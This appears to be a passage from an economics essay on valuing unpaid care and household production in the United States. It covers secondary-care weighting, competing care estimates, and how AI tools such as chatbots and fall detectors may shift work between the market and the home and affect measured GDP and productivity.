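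AI has changed direct care least. AARP's *Economic Value of Family Caregiving Reaches $1 Trillion Dollars Annually* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans who care for an adult relative or friend now provide high-intensity care, which can include bathing, dressing, wound care and injections. A person still has to change a wound dressing even when a chatbot explains how, which may be why care was under-represented in the chatbot conversations that Google analysed.

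Most valuations of care don't separate tasks such as administration and bathing. AARP applies one average hourly rate to all adult care, so its total could not show that only administration had shrunk.

### Cooking while watching a child

Secondary care is supervision during another activity, as when a parent cooks while a child plays nearby. The American Time Use Survey records it only for children under 13 and adults aged 65 or over. Oriana Tschudi is in neither group, so if her parents filled in a diary, the survey would count the time they spend feeding and lifting her but not the hours when they only need to be nearby.

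Ahmed and Hegewisch (2026), in *Unseen Efforts*, a working paper from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, a Washington think tank, measured both kinds of time. In 2024 American women spent an average of 0.8 hours a day on care as their main activity and 1.7 hours on secondary care. Men spent 0.5 and 1.1 hours. More than two-thirds of care time was therefore secondary. Ahmed and Hegewisch count it at half weight:

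*hours to value = hours of care as the main activity + 0.5 × hours of secondary care*

Suppose a father spends an hour feeding and bathing a toddler, two hours cooking and cleaning while the child plays, and three hours watching television with the child in the room. At $16.10 an hour, the day's care is worth $16.10 if only the first hour counts, $56.35 if the other five hours count at half weight as secondary care, and $96.60 if they count at full weight. In each case, a household account would add the two hours of cooking and cleaning separately.

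The same choice changes the national total by trillions of dollars:

| Weight on secondary care | Hours in 2024 | Value at $16.10 an hour | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 billion | $1.1 trillion | 3.7% |
| Half | 144 billion | $2.3 trillion | 7.9% |
| Full | 211 billion | $3.4 trillion | 11.6% |

The middle row is Ahmed and Hegewisch's own estimate. The other rows apply the wage they use to their average daily hours, which they round to the nearest tenth, so those totals are approximate. Women do roughly three-fifths of the care in every row, so the weight affects the total far more than it affects women's share.

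The half weight for secondary care follows research on overlapping activities that Maria Floro and Marjorie Miles published in 2003. Ahmed and Hegewisch describe it as deliberately conservative, because a carer who is doing something else gives the child only part of their attention. The case for full weight is that the parent cannot leave, and that a babysitter who reads while the child plays earns the full rate. The case for leaving secondary care out is that many parents would have been at home anyway and lose little by listening for a child.

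Payne's rule for simultaneous tasks, which counts both if the family would have to hire two people, suggests that the weight should depend on which tasks are combined. A nanny may well cook while minding a child, but an accountant would not mind a child while working. A single weight of one half treats cooking, watching television and doing a paid job from home the same. If the parent is doing paid work, GDP already includes the output of that hour, and the care estimate adds half an hour of childcare. That is reasonable if both jobs are done properly, which is not always the case.

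Bureaucracy Times quoted $7.4 trillion, which is $1.4 trillion above the top of GAO's main range. If secondary childcare explains that gap, including it would double GAO's highest figure for care, which is also $1.4 trillion.

Women's total care time fell from 2.8 to 2.5 hours a day between 2018 and 2024, and men's from 1.7 to 1.6. Ahmed and Hegewisch attribute part of the fall to there being fewer households with young children. Any estimate of AI's effect on these hours would have to allow for such changes in families.

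### Several totals of about a trillion dollars

Recent estimates of the value of unpaid care in the United States look similar but cover different things:

| Estimate | Who receives the care | Hours counted | Hourly rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2024 | Adults and children | Care as the main activity | Not a single rate | $1.1–1.4 trillion |
| Ahmed and Hegewisch, 2024 | Adults and children | Main activity plus half of secondary care | $7.25 to $17 | $1.0–2.4 trillion |
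| AARP, 2024 | Adults only | Hours from a survey of carers | $20.41 | $1.01 trillion |

Ahmed and Hegewisch's lowest total matches AARP's only because they count nearly three times as many hours as AARP does and value them at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The National Partnership, an advocacy group for women and families, uses diaries from 2025 in *Americans’ Unpaid Caregiving is Worth More Than $1 Trillion Each Year* (2026). Americans in those diaries spent an average of 234 hours a year on care as their main activity. At $17.10 an hour, the total is $1.1 trillion, at the bottom of GAO's range.

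Subtracting AARP's $1.01 trillion from GAO's $1.1 to $1.4 trillion does not give a reliable value for childcare. The difference is $100 to $400 billion, well below the $667 billion for childcare in the American household account. That account's figure for adult care, $155 billion, is less than a sixth of AARP's.

Most of that gap probably comes from what counts as care. AARP includes anyone who helps an adult with daily activities. *The Financial Strain and Savings Penalties for Caregiving*, from the Georgetown Center for Retirement Initiatives, counts a husband as a family carer if he helps his wife around the house because she has trouble moving. A time diary would normally record his vacuuming as housework, which GAO puts under domestic tasks. The two totals therefore overlap in GAO's domestic tasks as well as in its care category. According to the Georgetown Center, AARP's figure also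 includes a small number of relatives who are paid for caring. GDP should already include their pay.

AARP counts 59 million carers and 49.5 billion hours of care a year, and reports that carers average 27 hours a week. The 59 million are everyone who provided care at some point in the year, and about 37 million did so in any given month, according to *AARP Releases Report on Family Caregivers’ Contribution*, a summary by the care-home trade association AHCA/NCAL. At 27 hours a week, 37 million carers would provide about 52 billion hours a year, which is close to AARP's total, while 59 million would provide about 83 billion.

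Part of the trillion dollars comes from a higher hourly value for care, which AARP raised from $16.59 in its previous estimate to $20.41 because of higher wages for care workers and higher home care costs. At the old rate, the same 49.5 billion hours would be worth $821 billion. The rate also varies by state, from $14.12 in Louisiana to $27.05 in Washington, so the same care would be valued at nearly twice as much in Washington as in Louisiana.

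### Testing replacement cost on care

The replacement-cost method has several problems when applied to care, and the first is the wage. In *Data Infrastructure for Measuring the Care Economy*, a presentation to a National Academies panel, Scales (2025) put the median annual earnings of people who look after older and disabled adults at about $25,000. The National Partnership argues that care workers earn so little because the country has long underpaid women, especially women of colour, and that this low pay carries over into how people value unpaid care. It estimates that if care workers' pay rose by a quarter, Americans' unpaid care would be worth nearly $1.4 trillion instead of $1.1 trillion for the same hours of care.

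A national accountant could reply that the accounts have to take market prices as they are, even when those prices reflect injustice, and that using the wage care workers ought to earn would be a moral judgement. That is a fair answer as long as families can hire someone at the going wage, but some can't. The Tschudis qualify for state-funded support that would pay for home health aides, yet they have trouble finding reliable ones. For a family in their position, the going wage is a lower limit on the cost of a replacement.

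The relationship between the carer and the person receiving care may also be part of the service. Ahmed and Hegewisch acknowledge that market prices may never fully capture the emotional side of care. How much this matters depends on the task. A frightened child may want a parent and refuse a sitter, so hired care is a different and probably worse service. But a nurse may dress a wound better than a son does, and an insurance claim is the same whoever fills in the form. Low wages and the omission of the relationship from prices suggest that replacement cost undervalues comforting, but it could overvalue amateur nursing.

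The carer may value the time too. Schreyer and Diewert's model separates this benefit from the service itself, so it belongs in a measure of welfare and not in household output. Differences in care time by education are some evidence that people want the time. Women with a degree spent 2.8 hours a day on care in 2024, compared with 2.0 hours for women who had not finished high school. For men the figures were 2.0 and 1.1. If people only wanted the job done, we would expect those who can best afford help to do less of it themselves. Ahmed and Hegewisch describe care as partly a privilege. The difference between education levels also appears in their statistical model, which controls for age, marital status, employment and household size. The model does not control for the number of young children, which could explain some of the difference.

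Other carers have little choice. AARP's article also describes Lori Carter, 57, who moved back to Arizona to look after her 93-year-old mother and is effectively on duty around the clock. She chose a remote job so that she could fit the care around it, but lost the job in January. She attributes the loss to her employer's move towards AI. Her mother's income is slightly too high for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, so Carter cannot be paid as a carer. An estimate that values an hour of her care at the same wage as an hour a graduate spends playing with a toddler does not measure the welfare of either person.

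### Whether a device replaces the hour

Suppose a woman spends two hours every evening sitting with her father in case he falls. At AARP's rate, her time is worth $40.82. The family then buys a fall detector or an AI companion, a program that holds conversations with him:

| What happens | What the father receives | Recorded value of her evening |
|---|---|---|
| No device | Company, and help at once | $40.82 |
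| The detector is on, and she does her own paperwork in the next room | Help at once, but less company | $20.41 with secondary care at half weight, $0 without it |
| The detector is on, and she goes home | An alert if he falls, slower help and no company | $0 |
| The companion talks to him during the day, and she still comes in the evening | Company and help as before, plus conversation by day | $40.82 |

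The detector replaces her in noticing a fall but not in providing help or company, so crediting it with the full $40.82 would overstate what it does. Recording a loss of $40.82 when she goes home would also be wrong, because the father still has some protection and she is still on call. Employers often pay on-call staff a fraction of their normal rate, and that fraction would be a better guide to the value of her remaining duty than zero or the full wage.

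In the last row, the companion provides a new service, because nobody used to talk to the father during the day. If the daughter stopped coming because he had the companion, it would be a substitute for her visits, though he might not find it a good one. Estimates based on the carer's hours cannot show how good the service is, since they record no change in the first case and a loss in the second, whatever the father thinks of the conversations. The British account counts the hours of care that adults receive, so statisticians would have to decide whether a man alone with a fall detector is receiving care.

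Economists weigh these losses and gains differently. Nancy Folbre told Osmonbekov that the productivity debate concentrates on the office, though the productivity of caring for others also matters a great deal. She sees GAO's estimates as a reason to rethink efficiency. If the daughter's company is part of the service she provides, an evening without her does not provide the same service at a lower cost.

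Other economists stress the burden on the carer. Misty Heggeness described to Osmonbekov an invisible strain on mothers, who do most of the juggling between paid work and everyone's needs at home. Ahmed and Hegewisch cite research linking that juggling to stress and depressive symptoms, and note that carers lose years of pay and pension contributions. They argue that public spending to reduce families' reliance on unpaid care would be efficient as well as fair. A few reliable hours off duty might let someone like Carter look for work.

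The two views conflict less than they seem to. Folbre also calls unpaid work "very disempowering", however valuable it is, and wants men and women to share it more equally. Most carers would probably lose little of the relationship by handing over insurance claims or a night spent listening for a fall to AI, but more by handing over conversation. The important question is whether the person receiving care still has as much company as they want, which a figure for the carer's hours does not measure.

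### When the state provides the care

AI can lower GDP when governments provide the care. Free public services have no market price, so national accountants value them at what they cost to provide, which for care is mainly staff pay. If statisticians also measure the quantity of care by the staff and materials used, any technology that saves staff time reduces recorded output.

Suppose a town employs home carers who spend 500 hours a week visiting 50 people, at a full cost of $25 an hour. It then pays a domestic company $500 a week for monitoring and scheduling software, which lets it provide the same care with 400 hours of visits. Ignoring other costs and any change in prices, the output depends on how statisticians measure it:

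| Measure of weekly output | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | $12,500 | $10,500 | −16% |
| People looked after | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| People, adjusted for quality, if they do 5% better | 50 | 52.5 | +5% |
| People, adjusted for quality, if they do 10% worse | 50 | 45 | −10% |

When output is measured by its cost, GDP and the town's spending both fall by $2,000 a week, although 50 people still receive the same care. The town's value added falls by $2,500, and the software company and its suppliers add $500.

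The cost measure also misses most of the benefit if the town keeps all its carers. Visits now take eight hours a week per person instead of ten, so the same 500 hours would cover 62 people. Costs would rise by 4%, to $13,000, while the number of people receiving care would rise by 24%.

Counting the people cared for is better than counting costs, but it makes every cut in staff time look like a gain in productivity. If the software saved 100 hours by shortening conversations and hurrying people through their baths, the count would still be 50 people. To distinguish this from a real gain, statisticians would need evidence about quality, such as falls, hospital admissions or whether people can still wash and dress themselves. These outcomes are hard to interpret because many people receiving care are becoming frailer. Good care may only slow their decline, so statisticians should compare the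 outcomes with how people would have fared without it.

Governments also buy care from private firms, through programs such as Medicaid. GDP counts the firms' fees as the price of a service, but if a contract pays by the hour, a firm that uses AI to shorten its visits loses revenue, and recorded spending on care falls. Paying a fixed sum per person would avoid this, but the firm could then increase its profit by visiting less.

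### What the National Academies recommend

Researchers have long complained about the shortage of data on care. *Measuring Care Provision in the United States*, a working paper from two American research centres, called the available figures limited and fragmented. In a later study, *A Data Infrastructure for Measuring the Care Economy* (2026), a US National Academies panel chaired by Kosali Simon found that statistics on care rely on surveys, administrative records and industry estimates that were not designed to fit together.

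The panel's main proposal is a Care Economy Satellite Account, which would measure the value and hours of both paid and unpaid care. It also recommends collecting data on a wider range of care needs, refining the statistical categories for care jobs and industries, and making data from different sources easier to compare and share. The panel says a new care survey could fill gaps in what is known about people's care needs, care arrangements and unmet needs.

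Publishing hours alongside value would be especially useful for AI, because it would show whether a fall in the value of unpaid care came from fewer hours or lower wages. If the account also covered paid care, it would show whether a public service had taken over the hours that families no longer spent. Neither addition would show whether a machine had taken over those hours, or how well it did the work, so the proposed survey would have to cover devices as well as people.

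Such a survey might be broad, judging by the panel's instructions, which were to consider how to measure the intensity of people's needs, what counts as an unmet need, and care that relatives and other networks provide beyond the household. Unmet need matters for judging AI because a companion or a fall detector may serve someone who had no carer before. Carers' hours don't fall in that case, so a record of their time would miss the improvement.

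According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO suggests that better figures could help set stipends for people who look after disabled veterans at home. If officials based those stipends only on hours of hands-on care, a family that installed a monitor could lose money even though it was still on call all night.

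## When work moves between the market and the home

If a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her, GDP falls by her salary even if she does the same work. When millions of families change what they pay for and what they do themselves, this can affect a country's measured growth for decades. The largest such shift in the twentieth century was women's move into paid work. AI may now be moving some work the other way, from firms into the home.

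### Women, appliances and paid work

The share of American women who had a job or were looking for one rose from 37% in 1960 to 61% in 1997, according to *How women's labor has shaped the U.S. economy* (McKay, 2025). Between the 1960s and the 2010s, women's unpaid work hours fell by about a third, while men's rose by only about three hours a week.

When women moved from housework into paid work, GDP included what they produced in their jobs but subtracted nothing for the housework they gave up. Suppose a woman's new job adds $600 a week to GDP and she does 15 fewer hours of housework a week, worth $270 at a housekeeper's wage of $18 an hour. GDP rises by $600, but the total including household production rises by only $330.

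*Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts, 1965–2010* (Bridgman, Dugan and colleagues, 2012) found that adding household production lowered national growth between 1965 and 2010 from 6.9% to 6.7% a year, before adjusting for inflation. Because the difference compounds, ordinary GDP grew about a tenth more than the broader total over those 45 years. The gap narrowed after women's employment stopped rising. *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (Kanal and Kornegay, 2019) found that growth from 2003 to 2017 was 3.94% a year without household production and 3.82% with it.

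These corrections probably go too far, because the American account treats most of the time that appliances saved as lost production. Appliances probably mattered a good deal, since Bridgman found that only cooking moved significantly to the market between 1965 and 2021.

Coyle and colleagues credit the washing machine, the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator with giving women more leisure and more time for paid work. Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu argued in 2005 that appliances raised women's employment by cutting the time that housework took. Albanesi (2019), in *Changing Business Cycles*, also cites research on other causes, such as the contraceptive pill, infant formula, safer childbirth and the spread of jobs that depend less on physical strength. Pay in ordinary jobs also rose relative to housekeepers' pay, so an hour spent at home meant more in lost wages.

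### Why GDP rose while output per hour suffered

The economist Diane Coyle writes in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age* (2026) that married women's move into paid work helped raise official GDP and productivity growth in the 1970s and 1980s, citing Albanesi's study. The study supports this for GDP, but for productivity the result depends on the measure.

Albanesi estimates that output per paid hour would have grown about half a percentage point a year faster from 1978 to the mid-1990s without women's contribution. Many of the women who took jobs in the 1970s were younger, less experienced and less educated than the men already working. More workers also had to share the existing machines and buildings. An extra hour of women's work therefore added less to GDP than the average hour did.

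By contrast, women raised growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that extra hours and equipment do not explain, by about half a percentage point a year between 1975 and 1990. Albanesi's calculation treats all hours of work as equal, whatever the worker's skill, so gains in skill appear as TFP growth. Working women became much more skilled. McKay reports that the share of women in the labour force with a degree rose from 11% in 1970 to 48% in 2021. In the version of the study published in 2025, women's rising employment and education account for 30% of TFP growth between 1969 and 2017, according to the University of Miami's *Miami Herbert study shows women’s employment key driver of US economic growth* (2025).

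Albanesi's model contains no household production, so these estimates do not show how much of the growth came from leaving housework out of GDP. The household accounts provide that evidence. The two effects also differ because a woman who becomes a better engineer adds something new to the economy, while part of what a woman produces in her first year of paid work only replaces what she used to produce at home.

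### The reverse shift in 2020

Work moved towards the home when the pandemic closed workplaces. Bridgman, Craig and Kanal (2022), in *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts*, found that Americans' total hours of household production rose from 300 billion in 2019 to 308 billion in 2020. Most of the increase came from women leaving employment. Women without a job did about nine more hours a week than employed women, and for men the gap was five hours. Within each of these groups, weekly hours barely changed, as people shopped and drove less but cooked and cleaned more.

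GDP fell sharply in 2020, but the inflation-adjusted total including household production fell only slightly. The contrast depends partly on the wage the researchers used to value the hours of household production. Household workers' pay rose 16%, from $10.93 to $12.71 an hour, while hours rose by less than 3%. As a result, the value of the labour in household production rose from about $3.3 trillion in 2019 to $3.9 trillion in 2020. At the 2019 wage, it would have risen by only $87 billion.

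Bridgman and colleagues removed inflation with a general price index for services, so most of the jump in that one wage counted as extra production. They argue that some of this increase was real, because a clean house is worth more to people who spend all day in it. That is a reasonable point about welfare, but the house was no cleaner. The hours are also uncertain, because the survey's call centre was closed from 19 March to 11 May 2020 and the survey has no data for the strictest weeks of the lockdown.

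### A £12,000 lawyer and a free chatbot

In 2020 people lost their jobs first and then did more at home. With AI, a family may first stop buying a service, and the seller may lose work as a result. Coyle gives the example of a British high-street lawyer who might charge £12,000 to settle an estate, including obtaining probate, the legal authority to deal with a dead person's property. Chatbots can increasingly do much of the paperwork for free.

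If a family settles an estate with a chatbot instead of a lawyer who would have charged £12,000, household spending on legal services falls by that amount. Suppose the family spends 40 hours on the work. At an illustrative £20 an hour, a household account that uses replacement cost adds £800, so the total including household production still falls by £11,200, although the estate is settled either way. The heirs will probably spend some of the £12,000 on other things. GDP then recovers to the extent that people, possibly including the lawyer, are free to produce them.

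Not every family that uses a chatbot would have hired a lawyer. Take 100 families that settle an estate with a chatbot and 40 hours of their own time. Suppose 40 of them would otherwise have paid the £12,000, 35 would have done the work alone in 100 hours, and 25 would have left it undone, perhaps abandoning a small savings account:

| Without the chatbot, the family would have | Families | Change in GDP | Change in unpaid hours | Extra estates settled |
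|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired the lawyer | 40 | −£480,000 | +1,600 | 0 |
| Done it alone | 35 | £0 | −2,100 | 0 |
| Left it undone | 25 | £0 | +1,000 | 25 |
| **All** | **100** | **−£480,000** | **+500** | **25** |

GDP changes only because of the 40 families who would have paid a lawyer. It does not count the 2,100 hours that the next group saved or the 25 estates that would otherwise have stayed unsettled. The household account adds only £10,000 for the 500 extra hours overall. If some of the 60 families who would never have hired a lawyer now paid £500 to have one check the forms, GDP would rise. Coyle expects free tools to replace expensive professionals, but also to widen access to services and increase demand for products that complement them.

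The shares in the table are invented, and the sign of the effect on GDP depends on them. Probate is one of the few household tasks for which statisticians could check such shares, because the courts in England and Wales distinguish applications by families from applications by legal professionals. A rise in the share of applications made by families would show work moving from the market to the home. A rise in total applications, after allowing for the number of deaths, would suggest that more families were dealing with estates they used to leave alone. Neither change would prove that AI was the cause.

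Banks, travel agents and supermarkets have already handed work to their customers through online accounts, booking sites and self-service checkouts. More work could move to households. Coyle and colleagues find that eight groups of services that households could produce for themselves, including childcare, home healthcare and food services, accounted for about 11% of American non-farm jobs in 1990 and 15.7% in 2025. But much of that work is physical, and a chatbot cannot do it. The services more exposed to AI, such as coaching, interior design and filing government forms, still employ few people.

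### The effect on output per hour

Moving work home always lowers GDP at first, but it can raise or lower output per paid hour. Suppose an economy produces 5,000 in 100 paid hours, or 50 an hour. Families then use AI to do legal work that took ten of those hours and was worth 1,200. The paid economy now produces 3,800 in 90 hours, or 42.2 an hour. If the ten hours had instead been childminding worth 200, it would produce 4,800 in 90 hours, or 53.3 an hour. In both cases, the people still in paid work do the same work as before.

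The general formula is

*new output per hour = (Y − y) / (H − h)*

where Y and H are the economy's output and paid hours, and y and h are the output and hours that move home. The result is lower than before if the departing work produced more per hour than the average (y/h above Y/H), and higher if it produced less. The legal work produced 120 an hour and the childminding 20, on either side of the average of 50.

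The calculation changes if the displaced workers find other jobs. The table assumes that all ten hours go into new paid work:

| New work produces | After losing the legal work | After losing the childminding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no new jobs) | GDP 3,800, or 42.2 an hour | GDP 4,800, or 53.3 an hour |
| 30 an hour | GDP 4,100, or 41.0 an hour | GDP 5,100, or 51.0 an hour |
| 50 an hour | GDP 4,300, or 43.0 an hour | GDP 5,300, or 53.0 an hour |
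| 120 an hour | GDP 5,000, or 50.0 an hour | GDP 6,000, or 60.0 an hour |

Once paid hours return to 100, GDP and output per hour rise above their starting points only if the new jobs produce more per hour than the old ones did, regardless of the economy's average. A lawyer who takes a job producing 30 an hour adds 300 to GDP but lowers output per hour from 42.2 to 41.0, much as women's entry into paid work did in the 1970s.

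None of these figures shows whether the country has become better at settling estates, because that depends on how many unpaid hours the families need. If they do all the legal work in 4 hours instead of the 10 it took the lawyers, the whole economy, including the home, still produces 5,000 at the original prices, but in 94 hours. Overall productivity rises to 53.2 an hour, while the official figure falls to 42.2. If the families take 10 hours, overall productivity stays at 50, and if they take 15, it drops to 47.6. A household account based on wages does not correct the official figure. At 20 an hour, it values the families' 4 hours at 80, which makes the combined figure 41.3.

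The best-known American productivity series covers non-farm businesses and excludes workers whom households employ directly. A family that dismisses its own nanny therefore lowers GDP without affecting the series, but a family that stops using a commercial nursery affects both.

### What people do with the time AI frees

AI's effect on GDP also depends on what people do with the time it saves, as the effect of appliances did. Take the person whose assistant saves six hours of paperwork a week, worth $108 at a housekeeper's wage, and suppose that an hour of paid work produces $50, which is also the economy's average:

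| Use of the six hours | GDP | Output per paid hour | Household production at replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | +$300 | No change | No change |
| Other unpaid work | No change | No change | +$108 |
| Rest | No change | No change | No change |

The last column leaves out the $108 that the account deducts for the paperwork. Someone who spends the saved hours cooking therefore has no net gain or loss.

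Paid work is the only use of the saved time that raises GDP, and most employees cannot simply work an extra half hour for pay. If someone with a 40-hour week added the 30 minutes a week that Google assumed AI might save, they would work 1.25% longer. If the whole workforce did this, GDP would rise once by something like 1%, with no gain in output per hour.

The time AI could save people on government bureaucracy is also limited. Coyle cites the journalist Annie Lowrey's figure that Americans spend an average of six working days a year on it. At eight hours a day, that is about 55 minutes a week, so AI would have to remove more than half of that time to save 30 minutes a week from this alone. Coyle notes that governments using AI have focused more on saving the state money than on saving citizens time. An office that replaces its clerks with an online form could report higher productivity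 while the public does more of the work.

The browsing study of American households found that people who adopted ChatGPT spent more time on leisure sites and no less on productive ones, which suggests that time freed at home often becomes leisure. Some of the time AI saves at work also becomes leisure. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. The 37% who had used generative AI for work in the previous week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%. Across the whole workforce, the saving was 1.4%.

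Suh and Oh also asked users how much they produced now, if their output before AI was 100. Users who had saved more time had not increased their output more (the correlation was 0.008). On-the-job leisure, or time at work spent not working, grew by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time. Workers who saved more time reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even at the same level of output.

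Official statistics would show little of this. Many records would still count an employee who is paid for 40 hours but now works 38.5 as working 40, so recorded output per hour would not change. If the employer let the same person leave an hour and a half early, it would rise by about 4%. The worker benefits similarly in both cases, though free time at home is probably worth more than spare time at work. Some workers may also use the spare time to pay bills or book a doctor's appointment, in which case the employer is paying for household production.

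The Korean figures depend on people's own estimates of how much time they saved and how much they produced. Errors in both answers would push the correlation towards zero, so a real link may have gone undetected. The 1.3 points of extra leisure seem to explain only about a third of the 3.8% saving. Suh and Oh think that people moved some of the rest to other tasks, and about half of users had saved hardly any time. Their finding that workers keep much of the gain is plausible for salaried staff with fixed targets, but less so for people who are paid by the piece or run their own business.

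### Missing from the figures, or still small?

US productivity has grown faster than it did before the pandemic, but only slightly faster than its long-run average. Output per hour in non-farm businesses rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020.

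One quarter's figure is weak evidence about AI. The bureau's first estimate of that quarterly rate was 3.6%, and its first estimate for the year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), was 0.3 points lower than the revised one. The formula for work that moves home also applies to workers who leave. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) points out that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. Their departure raises average productivity even if nobody becomes more productive.

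The simplest explanation for AI's faint trace is that its effect has been small so far. The Economist reported that generative AI was in use for 4.1% of American working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% in mid-2025. Studies of real workplaces find that it raises productivity by 15–30% in the tasks where people use it. Multiplying the increase of 1.6 points by those gains gives roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points of extra productivity growth in a year:

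*1.6 points × 15% to 30% = 0.24 to 0.48 points*

The Economist considers even this too generous, because the calculation assumes that workers use all the saved time productively. The Korean survey suggests they do not. In another study, nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in labour productivity at their own firms, where errors in national price indices matter less. The usual historical comparison is with factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors but became much more efficient only decades later, after their owners redesigned the floor plan. These estimates date from early 2026 or before, and both AI systems and the way firms use them have changed quickly since then.

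The other explanation is that the gains exist but statisticians miss them. Korinek and McKelvey note that spending on AI is spread over dozens of industry categories, that most AI output is an input to other products, and that price indices adjust too little for improvements in quality. They cite Jerry Hausman's 1999 estimate that the official telephone price index rose 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it was slow to include mobile phones. The quality adjustment matters most for growth, because scattered spending is still counted in the total, and an input that makes a bank more productive should show up in the bank's output if statisticians measure that output properly. Korinek and McKelvey accept that slow adoption is almost certainly part of the explanation.

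Economists had a similar argument about the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004. Some thought smartphones and free services such as search engines had created large gains that GDP missed. In 2016 David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that statisticians did understate improvements in computers and similar equipment, but that this had reduced measured growth more before the slowdown than after it. They treated the benefits of free services as gains in what people do with their own time, and found them too small to make up for the slower growth in the market.

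Chad Syverson estimated in 2017 that the American economy would have produced about $3 trillion a year more by 2015 if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. Estimates of what internet services were worth to their users fell far short of that. The productivity slowdown had also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no larger in those that used or produced more information technology.

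Syverson's comparison can be repeated for AI. American users' consumer surplus from AI rose by $67 billion, to $183 billion, in the year to July 2026. That increase is about 0.2% of GDP, so counting all of it as output would have raised growth over that year by only about 0.2 percentage points, close to the bottom of The Economist's range for the gain at work. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for 2025 is far larger, at four points of extra growth, but it assumes that every improvement in AI models passes straight into the things people buy. On the evidence up to early 2026, slow and partial use explains more of the missing boom than mismeasurement does.

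The comparison with the earlier free services is imperfect, however. Search engines and social networks mostly added something to people's leisure that GDP never counted. A chatbot that replaces a lawyer also provides a benefit GDP doesn't count, but it removes a fee that GDP did count, so measured growth can fall because the service improved. Estimates of consumer surplus do not include this loss of recorded output.

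Even a small shift would affect the figures. If one paid hour in every thousand moved home within a year, and those hours produced twice the average, measured growth in output per hour would be about 0.1 percentage points lower that year. In a workforce of 160 million, those hours would be the work of roughly 160,000 people. Nobody has yet measured how much paid work has moved in this way. Jobs in services that households could do for themselves grew up to 2025, so there is no sign of a general shift away from paid services, but growth in care and catering jobs could easily hide a fall in a much smaller trade such as tax preparation.
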